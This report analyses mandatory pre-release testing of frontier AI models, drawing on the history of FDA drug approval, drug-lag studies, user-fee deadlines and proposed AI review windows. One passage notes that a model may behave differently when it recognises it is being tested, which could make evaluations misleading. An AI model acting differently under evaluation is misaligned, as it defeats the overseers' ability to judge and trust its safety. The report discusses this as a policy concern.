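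Exempting open-weight models from testing could hurt the firms the exemption is meant to protect. Some people in Nolan's account fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think the exemption helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles.

The big companies' motives deserve some suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that they are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. However, Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against even voluntary review in May, which would be odd if every large company expected review to protect it. Neither side has much data. GovAI's data cover four very large developers, so we can't tell from them whether small ones wait longer, and the other evidence is mostly argument and testimony.

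### Fewer withdrawals and more willing buyers

Testing before launch could save a developer money by catching a fault that would otherwise force it to withdraw the model. In the revenue example, taking the new model off the market for 18 days, the length of time the controls on Fable 5 lasted, would cost about $197 million in sales. A test that cost $153 million per launch would have to prevent such a withdrawal in more than three out of four launches to pay for itself. If a withdrawal also drove away 2% of existing business for a year, preventing one in about every six launches would be enough. If the test added a delay of two days instead of 14, it would have to prevent far fewer withdrawals to pay for itself.

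Nobody knows how many withdrawals testing would prevent. Fable 5, the obvious example, was withdrawn despite extensive testing before launch, which counts somewhat against the idea that testing prevents withdrawals.

There is also little evidence that buyers prefer tested models. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that the restricted release of Mythos was good for Anthropic's brand and "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". This is one expert's opinion about a company that chose to limit access. A legal requirement would give every tested model the same credential, so it might persuade cautious firms to buy AI without giving any seller an advantage over another. Business demand for the heavily tested Fable 5 was weak, which gives no sign of a large effect, though analysts mostly blamed the model's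 price.

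## What did slow drug approval cost, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. In the early 1970s, doctors and economists began estimating what patients lost by waiting for approval, and their conclusions are now cited in arguments about AI. On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might require new AI models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, puts the death toll from FDA delays in the tens of thousands per decade and warns that requiring approval for AI would repeat the harm across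 the whole economy.

The White House soon played down Hassett's remark, but in October Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*).

### The law before and after thalidomide

Under the 1938 law, a company sent the FDA evidence that its drug was safe and could start selling it unless the FDA rejected the application within 60 days. Lawyers call this deemed approval. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked. Companies could also hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977).

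Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to allow its sale in the United States because she judged the manufacturer's safety data incomplete. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of European children were born with missing or shortened limbs. *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account by Clarke, describes how press coverage of Kelsey's refusal revived a drug regulation bill that Congress had largely ignored.

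The United States didn't escape completely. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the tablets early in pregnancy.

Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* unanimously. They require "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies by qualified experts, that a drug has the effect its maker claims. They also ended deemed approval, so a drug now stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline. The agency has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. A company that is refused can appeal to a federal court.

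The clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, object that the old law had already kept thalidomide off the market and that the new requirements would not have prevented a similar disaster. Their objection is persuasive about proof of efficacy, which would not have revealed a danger to unborn children, but less so about the rest of the law, which tightened control over the kind of loose experiment in which those 2.5 million tablets were given out.

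Drug applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968. By one estimate, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972.

### Wardell counts the missing drugs

William Wardell of the University of Rochester studied whether Americans were getting new medicines later than people elsewhere, a delay that became known as the drug lag. Wardell (1973), *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries' markets from 1962 to 1971. Britain had a safety committee, but companies complied with it voluntarily until 1971, and it left most judgements about efficacy to doctors.

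He found 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine. Of these, 82 were on sale in both countries by the end of 1971, and the other 98 were on sale in only one. Fourteen of the 82 had reached both markets in the same year. The table shows the rest.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 |
| Their average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
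| Drugs sold only here | 77 | 21 |
| Average time on sale by the end of 1971 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |

Britain had 120 "drug-years" (drugs multiplied by years) of earlier access to the shared drugs, compared with 59 for the United States. For the exclusive drugs, the figures were 256 and 68. The gap was widest for heart, lung and stomach medicines, diuretics and antibacterial drugs, and there was hardly any gap in cancer treatment.

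Counting drugs this way gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variant, so Wardell and Lasagna also looked at what the missing drugs did. The United States was the 51st country to get rifampin, a highly effective and relatively safe treatment for tuberculosis, and the 56th to get cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks.

Britain had a relatively safe sleeping pill, nitrazepam, five years before the United States approved anything comparable. Over five years, at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that an earlier switch to such a drug could have prevented a third of the deaths from sleeping pills, or about 1,200 if sleeping pills caused nearly all the deaths. They admit that the evidence is circumstantial. They based the one-third figure on nitrazepam's share of prescriptions in New Zealand,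 where a national poisons centre had recommended such drugs. American doctors might have been slower to change.

They compared these losses with the harm that Britain suffered from drugs the United States never approved. They found two medicines that Britain had withdrawn or restricted, one for heart disease and one for arthritis, and a disinfectant that damaged babies' skin when used on nappies. The total harm was small, and they concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

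I find no reason in their figures to doubt that a lag existed.

The cause of Britain's lead is harder to establish. Wardell's count starts in 1962, so it can't show whether Britain was already ahead before the law changed. Blaming the law also assumes, as Seidman points out, that the two countries' rules had been much more alike until then. The benefits of the extra British drugs were also uncertain at the time. Wardell and Lasagna wrote that Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, was a distinct medical advantage if the drug did prevent vascular disease. A large American trial then failed to show a benefit in patients who had already had a heart attack.

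### Peltzman puts a price on the law

In 1973, the Chicago school economist Sam Peltzman instead studied one country over time. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the market, measured by things like prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used it to forecast how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old law. The actual number was far lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. New chemical entities, meaning compounds nobody had marketed before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70.

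He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later to test whether the law had at least saved patients from useless drugs. If advertising had fooled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned better. It barely dropped, so he concluded that little money had been wasted. In Seidman's summary, patients gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. That is a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

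The test of demand is weak because steady demand may mean only that nobody discovered a drug was ineffective. In Seidman's own description of the market, a doctor who treats patients one at a time, without controlled experiments, learns little about whether a drug works and depends heavily on the manufacturer for information. But Peltzman also checked three sets of expert ratings, in which experts classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962.

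On safety, he compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying a major advance. He estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have killed 13,000 people and cost the United States $2 billion. This delay is hypothetical, because those drugs arrived before 1962. The example shows how much harm a delay can do when a drug is a major advance, but few drugs are.

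### Other explanations for the decline

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out that the main problem with Peltzman's forecast is that it left out everything on the supply side. Any other change after 1962 that made drugs harder to invent or sell would show up in his results as an effect of the law.

Several things other than FDA regulation may have reduced the number of new drugs. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought that this alone would have cut the number of adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to avoid lawsuits. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that the easy discoveries had been used up in the 1950s, and pointed out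 that approvals of new drugs were also falling in England, France and Germany.

A worldwide shortage of discoveries could explain much of the decline in new drugs that Peltzman found, but it can't explain why a drug already on sale in London took years to reach New York. So Wardell's evidence of delay is fairly robust, while Peltzman's estimate of how many drugs were never developed because of the law is better read as an upper limit.

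Schmidt had argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant, and that the rate of important new ones had been stable for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues reply that experts don't agree on which drugs are important, and that most academic lists show a decline. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell, from 20% for those launched in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those launched in 1967–71, measured at the end of each period. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value, since a drug that saves everyone with a rare disease may sell little.

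### Why regulators notice one kind of error more

A regulator can approve a harmful product or hold back a good one. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may have a lawyer, a doctor can report the injury, and Congress can ask the official who signed the approval to explain. When someone dies because a treatment is two years late, the death is usually counted as one from the disease. Critics of the FDA call these deaths the "invisible graveyard".

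Wardell and Lasagna wrote that a new drug causing as many deaths as the old sleeping pills would count as a major disaster, whereas deaths from failing to introduce a drug had "gone unremarked". Even people with a professional interest often didn't know which drugs were missing. In a Rochester survey, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of twelve drugs unavailable in the United States. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study, whether or not it would help patients.

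Delay can become visible when the people it affects are organised and know what they are waiting for. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments.

An AI reviewer would face complaints about delay much sooner than the FDA does. The developer of a waiting model is usually a large company with lobbyists, and its customers know the model's name. OpenAI complained publicly about the June preview of GPT-5.6 on the day it began. Harm from a released model may also be harder to trace than a drug injury, because investigators of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one. An AI reviewer would probably be less biased towards caution than the FDA, although small benefits spread over millions of users would still go mostly unnoticed.

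### The lag disappears

The gap persisted into the 1980s. *The drug lag*, a later study of the same two countries, found that from 1977 to 1987 Britain was first with 114 of the drugs available in both countries and the United States with 41. When Britain was first, it led by about five years on average; when the United States was first, it led by less than two and a half. The delay was no shorter in the second half of the period than in the first. But 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much smaller difference than the 77 to 21 that Wardell had found.

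The United States went from lagging to leading in drug approval after Congress introduced fees and review deadlines in 1992. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Downing and colleagues compared approvals by the American, European and Canadian agencies from 2001 to 2010. Of the 190 new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved first in the United States, as were 86% of the 154 approved in both the United States and Canada. The median FDA review took 322 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. A follow-up for 2011 to 2015 found medians of 306 days for the FDA and 383 for the European agency.

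Fast review is only part of the reason. High American prices also give companies a reason to apply first in the United States, and the FDA asks for less evidence in some cases. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of the products had used at least one special designation or faster route. Since 1992, more than one in ten new drugs have won accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that may not mean patients live longer.

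Critics blamed much of the lag in drug approvals on the rule that a regulator's silence doesn't count as approval. That rule was still in force when the lag disappeared, so requiring an explicit decision has been compatible with being first to approve new drugs.

### Years of trials, weeks of tests

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* sets the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop beside AI models that come and go in 10 to 15 months. The contrast is misleading, because the drug figure starts with discovery in the laboratory. The matching figure for AI would include the research and training that come before any test. (The article also has the FDA approving the beta blocker propranolol for angina in 1978. Wardell and Lasagna, writing earlier, date that approval to 1973.)

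A fairer comparison starts when human trials begin. From there, the median drug approved between 1995 and 2008 took about seven years. Most of that time went on trials, which are slow because adding volunteers can't reveal in a month what a drug does after two years. Agent tests of a frontier model take about two weeks, and the White House asks for up to 30 days in its voluntary order of June 2026, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Wardell's average British lead of 2.8 years is almost 80 times the 13 days by which the government's request delayed GPT-5.6.

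AI testers can also repeat a test far more cheaply. If a failure occurs with frequency f, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Wardell and Lasagna calculate that a trial needs 300 patients for a 95% chance of detecting a side effect that strikes one in 100. For one in 20,000, roughly the frequency of some fatal blood disorders caused by drugs, the formula gives about 60,000 patients, too many for any trial before marketing. A tester can easily put 60,000 short questions to a model, but running and checking 60,000 agent tasks that each last hours is much harder. The formula also only works if the trials resemble real use. Unlike a molecule, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a very large number of runs can give the wrong answer.

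Much of the extra work after 1962 went into proving that drugs were effective, and the main proposals for AI testing do not require developers to prove that their models are effective. Dario Amodei's proposal covers four dangers and leaves customers to judge how well a model works. These proposals are closer to the 1938 safety review, although requiring models to be "proven safe", in Hassett's phrase, would be stricter than that review. Wardell and Lasagna thought it was impossible to prove that a drug carries no risk, and a law that required such proof for general-purpose models could delay them as badly as the critics fear.

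### Who takes the risk

Wardell and Lasagna's main argument against the FDA was that a doctor and a patient should weigh a drug's risks and benefits together. The patient takes the risk, gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug. This argument doesn't transfer to dangerous AI capabilities. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to the risk, and the attacker has no reason to consider the hospital's losses. This risk to third parties makes testing before release easier to justify for AI than for most medicines.

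Waiting also affects drug and AI users differently. A patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis may have no alternative, whereas a programmer waiting for a new model can still use the old one. Users of a delayed model lose only its improvement over existing models for the length of the delay, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a delay could "slow or stop progress across the entire economy." But a general-purpose model has far more users than any drug, so a small loss for each can add up to a large one. Some users also protect other people. If attackers already have a comparable model, withholding the new one from people who fix software can do more harm than it prevents.

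### Short product lives and recall

Propranolol is still in common use some sixty years after its launch. If a drug remains useful for 30 years, a lag of 2.8 years takes away about 9% of that time. For a model with a useful life of 10 to 15 months, a two-week delay would take away 3% to 5%, but a six-month review would take away 40% to 60%. A review on the FDA's present timetable, though fast for a drug, could last longer than the model's useful life. One approval can serve a drug for decades, but because models are replaced quickly, an AI developer would need a new test for each major one. The developer might also need to test changes in between, because it can retrain a model or alter its safeguards after the test, whereas drug makers must keep their product the same.

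Recalling an AI model is mostly easier than recalling a drug. The 1962 law lets the government immediately suspend approval of a drug that is an imminent hazard, but people still have the pills at home. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user after receiving a letter on a Friday evening. Wardell and Lasagna argued that regulators could approve drugs much sooner if companies released them gradually and watched closely for harm. With poor monitoring, they wrote, approval is "a grave and essentially irreversible" decision and regulators should delay it as long as possible.

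Applied to AI, their reasoning supports a short test for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor use and shut the model down. It supports a more demanding test for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The White House's August 2026 framework reportedly does the reverse by exempting open models. Even for a hosted model, recall only stops further harm and can't undo an attack or return stolen data.

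### The FDA as a model of procedure

Some of the disagreement over an "FDA for AI" is more about fair process than speed. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, considers FDA-style approval unsuited to a fast-moving technology, but thinks the informal system of summer 2026 might be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds under a law that Congress wrote, and companies can appeal. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a danger that the government had not explained in writing. Tech Policy Press argues that the White House plan never resembled the FDA, which can't set aside its approval rules because they inconvenience companies. The leaked May draft also assigned the classified evaluations to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service.

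Not all supporters of approval want it immediately. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering an approval system for frontier AI, but lists steps governments should take first. Just Security calls the government's classified cyber benchmark, created by the June order, a sound foundation for mandatory review, and criticizes the administration's decision to make the review voluntary.

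### Foreign sellers

The 1962 law says that "no person" may put a new drug on the American market without approval. A British company had to pass the same review as an American one, so the lag harmed American patients without giving foreign firms an advantage in the American market. The lag did push some business abroad. American companies often launched new drugs in other countries first, and they built factories there because they couldn't export unapproved drugs from the United States.

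A law on AI testing could bind foreign sellers in the same way, at least those that offer hosted models or sell to American businesses. It would be much harder to enforce against open-weight models, which anyone can download from a server abroad. It also wouldn't slow a Chinese developer's sales in other countries or its work on the next model. Delay could do more harm in AI than in medicine, because a country may not be able to regain a lost technological lead, whereas it can still buy a medicine that arrives late. The drug studies measured how long patients waited and did not estimate that kind of loss.

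## What did review deadlines change at the FDA?

Congress introduced fees and deadlines for drug reviews in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, companies pay the FDA a fee when they submit a drug for approval. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and, in return, commits to acting on a set share of applications by a goal date. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists application fees of $100,000 for 1993, rising to $233,000 for 1996.

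The FDA's goal was to review priority drugs, which clearly improve on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, within six months and all others within 12. In 1997 the 12-month goal was shortened to ten months. The FDA is supposed to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications.

The FDA can meet a review deadline by either approving the drug or turning it down. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, because Congress ended deemed approval in 1962. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadline. The pressure to meet it is financial. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay for its reviewers if it misses too many deadlines. They add that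 once a deadline has passed, the drug no longer counts towards the yearly goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

Congress renews the programme every five years, after the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry. Before one renewal, FDA officials held 70 closed meetings with drug company executives and lobbyists between September 2015 and January 2016, according to POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*. By then drug makers were paying for almost three quarters of the agency's work on prescription drugs. If AI developers had to pay a fee for testing, they might gain similar influence over its terms.

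### More staff, faster reviews

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The 2001 average was still far longer than the ten-month goal, partly because a company can answer the FDA's objections and resubmit, which starts a new round of review.

The fees, extra staff and deadlines arrived together, so comparing review times before and after 1992 can't separate their effects. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. At that rate, about 420 extra staff would account for the whole fall from 33 months to 19. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) adds that increased federal funding had been expanding the staff rapidly for about five years before the act took effect. The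 researchers credited this long rise in staff, rather than any particular feature of the act, for the faster reviews.

Adding staff can't keep shortening reviews at the same rate indefinitely. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. At 3.3 months per 100 employees, that growth would have cut 45 months from a review, more than the average review took in 1991.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

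Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led the staffing study, later found that deadlines had an effect separate from that of staffing. For the 2012 paper, he and his co-authors examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of its review, controlling for the number of staff. The table shows their estimates for standard drugs, relative to a baseline of 1.

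| Month of review | No deadline (before 1993) | 12-month deadline (1993–97) | Ten-month deadline (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak in approvals moved with it, which hiring more staff can't explain. Priority drugs were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

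Bunching doesn't show how much the deadline shortened the average review. Without the deadline, some of the drugs in the peak would have waited longer, but reviewers might have finished others sooner. Under the ten-month deadline, the estimated likelihood of approval was zero in months eight and nine, which suggests that some reviewers used all the time they had. The sample also includes only approved drugs, so it can't show how often the FDA met the deadline by rejecting a drug.

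### Are last-minute approvals less safe?

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on a drug label. In the version that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in March, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had one of these outcomes, compared with 3% of the others.

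The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted "four or five" of the warnings but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. With corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

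Those percentages represent 13 drugs and 11 drugs. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been roughly 11% and 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Small errors in the records could therefore change the conclusion.

The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the company's experience and the year. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high. The paper's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings. The size of the difference in risk is therefore much less certain than its direction.

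Difficulty alone does not explain very well why drugs approved just before their deadlines caused more trouble. These drugs may have been harder cases that would have done so however long the FDA took, and the controls account for some of this difference. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably among the hardest cases of all.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Among the drugs reviewed under deadlines, those approved just before the deadline seemed less likely than the rest to go before a committee, but that difference was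 statistically significant in only one of two models.

Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they reported that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they had removed errors from the data and added factors the original analysis had left out. All three then joined a larger team that tried to predict safety problems from information available during review. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), the team concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen most of these problems. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the team studied more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the goal date predicted neither withdrawals nor boxed warnings. Only 11 of the drugs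 were withdrawn and 30 received such warnings, so the study could have missed a real effect.

A separate group, Downing and colleagues, followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It approved about 24% of them near the review deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among these as among the rest (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as those with longer reviews. Speed by itself therefore doesn't look dangerous, although the quickest reviews may have been the easiest. Three of the safety problems were withdrawals, and the rest were less drastic, with 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications over a median of almost 12 years (Healio, 2017).

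Bunching also happens without any legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of American approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Cohen, Gurun and Li think reviewers like to clear their desks before a break. Drugs approved in these periods had more reported side effects, including deaths, and the problem was worst in Decembers when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier in the year.

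This helps answer the objection about hard cases, because the deadline for a difficult drug can fall in any month and the December drugs were no more novel than the others. But the study relies on voluntary reports of side effects, and widely used drugs attract more reports. Its estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is very rough. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from the busiest periods a second review before they go on sale.

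Studies comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 act have found mixed results. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, cites a study that found an increase in both warnings and withdrawals. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of rushing to meet the deadline.

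### Life-years gained and lost

The benefit of earlier access to good drugs might outweigh the harm from any bad decisions that deadlines cause. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster review under the act's first two five-year terms was worth $14–31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years if a year of life is valued at $100,000. They estimated that the drugs the FDA approved under those terms and later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

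Philipson and colleagues converted the gain from a dollar figure rather than counting patients who lived longer, and $7–11 billion of that figure was extra profit for drug companies. Their estimate of the loss attributes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs to faster review, which favors critics of the act because the FDA might have approved some of those drugs anyway. But the estimate also relies on voluntary reports of side effects, which probably makes it much too low.

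Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) used the medical records of patients in California to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44% of them fatal, which would mean 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, between 630,000 and a million life-years were lost to Vioxx alone, at least twice the highest estimate of life-years gained.

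An FDA official dismissed the deaths in Graham's estimate as the product of a mathematical model. Even if the estimate is right, the 1992 act is to blame for those deaths only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. On these figures, the chance of that needed for the expected loss to cancel the gain is somewhere between 14% and 49%. Nobody knows what the actual chance was, so the net effect of faster review on health depends heavily on how one judges a single drug.

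### Thirty days to stop a trial

American drug law does treat the FDA's silence as permission at an earlier stage. Before first testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. Under the FDA's regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives these documents unless it imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can do so if the volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are not qualified, or if there is too little information to judge the risk.

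A hold reverses the default, and the trial can't start until the company has answered the FDA's objections and received permission, even if the agency is slow to reply. Missing information is a ground for a hold, so a company gains little by sending an incomplete application and hoping that nobody reads it in time. The FDA can also impose a hold on a trial that has already begun.

Letting a first trial begin by default if the FDA doesn't respond is less risky than letting a drug go on sale that way. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers whom doctors watch closely, and an ethics committee must also approve it. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be the first step of a staged release rather than a public launch.

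### How strong is the evidence?

There is strong evidence that money shortened reviews, because review times fell as staff grew, and staff growth began before the act. Deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions, since the peak in approvals moved when the deadline did. They probably also shortened the average review, but it is uncertain how much they did so apart from the fees, because the act tied the two together.

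There is moderate evidence that last-minute decisions are worse. Downing and colleagues found this link in a separate analysis, and the December approvals show a similar pattern, but the FDA's economists could not reproduce it and the number of withdrawn drugs is small. If the link is real, a regulator can reduce the harm by hiring enough reviewers to finish most cases well before the deadline.

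## How would a fixed maximum review window for AI work?

If the FDA misses a deadline, it risks losing fee money, but the drug stays off the market. A review window for frontier AI could protect developers more directly, by letting them release a model once the time runs out. That would put a ceiling on added delay. Let L be the length of the window in days, counted from the day the developer asks for a tester. W, T and P are still the wait for a tester, the length of the test and the developer's own preparation time. Then

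D = max(0, min(W + T, L) − P)

With a 30-day window and 20 days of preparation, D can't exceed 10 days, no matter how long the queue is or how slow the test is. But some models would reach the public before anyone had finished testing them.

### What a law would have to settle

The review window can start when the developer delivers a model, when the reviewer accepts the submission as complete, or when the test begins. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, OpenAI took a week after the first delivery to say which version was final. If METR had had a two-week window that opened on first delivery, half of it would have gone by then. Starting the window when the test begins avoids this problem but doesn't limit how long a developer waits in a queue. In the earlier example of three teams and 30-day tests, 44% of models had to wait for a team. If a 30-day window had opened on submission,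 the wait would have left testers with less than the 30 days they needed for each of those models.

The right length for the window depends on which tests the law is meant to leave time for. Two weeks is enough for agent tests of a model that resembles its predecessors, but a laboratory trial with volunteers takes months. A law can also let the reviewer stop the clock, usually while the developer supplies missing information, or extend the deadline. Stopping the clock makes the developer bear the delay from an incomplete submission, while an extension gives more time to a reviewer who is late for any reason, including a staff shortage.

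When test results are unclear, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. An ambiguous result blocks release if the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, but allows it if the reviewer has to show that the model is dangerous. Because evidence about misalignment is often ambiguous, the choice of who has the burden could affect more releases than the length of the window does.

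Developers will also want a right of appeal, but an ordinary lawsuit is too slow. A six-month case could last half of a model's useful life. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the Fable order, and the government lifted the controls a week later, long before a normal case would have ended.

Finally, the law has to specify what happens if the reviewer hasn't finished when the window closes. Under deemed approval, the developer may release the model. Under a continued hold, the developer has to keep waiting, so the deadline is only a target. A third rule lets the developer release the model unless the reviewer persuades a court to block it.

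### An eight-week biology test in a 30-day window

Suppose a test of whether a model helps people make a virus takes 56 days and starts as soon as the developer submits the model. The review window is 30 days. Without a testing law, the developer would have launched after 20 days.

| Rule on day 30 | Launch | Added delay | Public use before the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 30 | 10 days | 26 days |
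| Continued hold | Day 56, if the model passes | 36 days | None |
| Court refuses to block the model | Day 30, or soon after the ruling | 10 days or slightly more | Up to 26 days |
| Court blocks the model until the test ends | Day 56, if the model passes | 36 days | None |
| Release, but after one 30-day extension | Day 56, if the model passes | 36 days | None |

The court rule would usually work like deemed approval, unless the law lets a judge order a short hold simply because a test is unfinished. On day 30 the test is barely half done, and a laboratory trial may have no results because no volunteer has finished. In the earlier revenue example, the new model brought in about $11 million a day, and a judge would probably be reluctant to stop sales on that scale because of a test with no findings.

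Whether the extra 26 days are worth it depends on what the test might find. On the same revenue figures, they would cost the developer about $285 million in sales if the model's successor still arrived on time. If users value the model at twice its price, they lose another $285 million, for a total of $570 million. With a 1% chance that the finished test would show the model should stay off the market, the hold is worthwhile only if releasing such a model 26 days early would do more than $57 billion of harm on average. With a 10% chance, the figure is $5.7 billion. An engineered pandemic could easily do more harm than either figure, while a failed attempt by a few amateurs would do far less.

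This calculation assumes the developer can withdraw the model on day 56. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so the harm could go on for years and the case for holding the model is much stronger.

### From 90 days to 30

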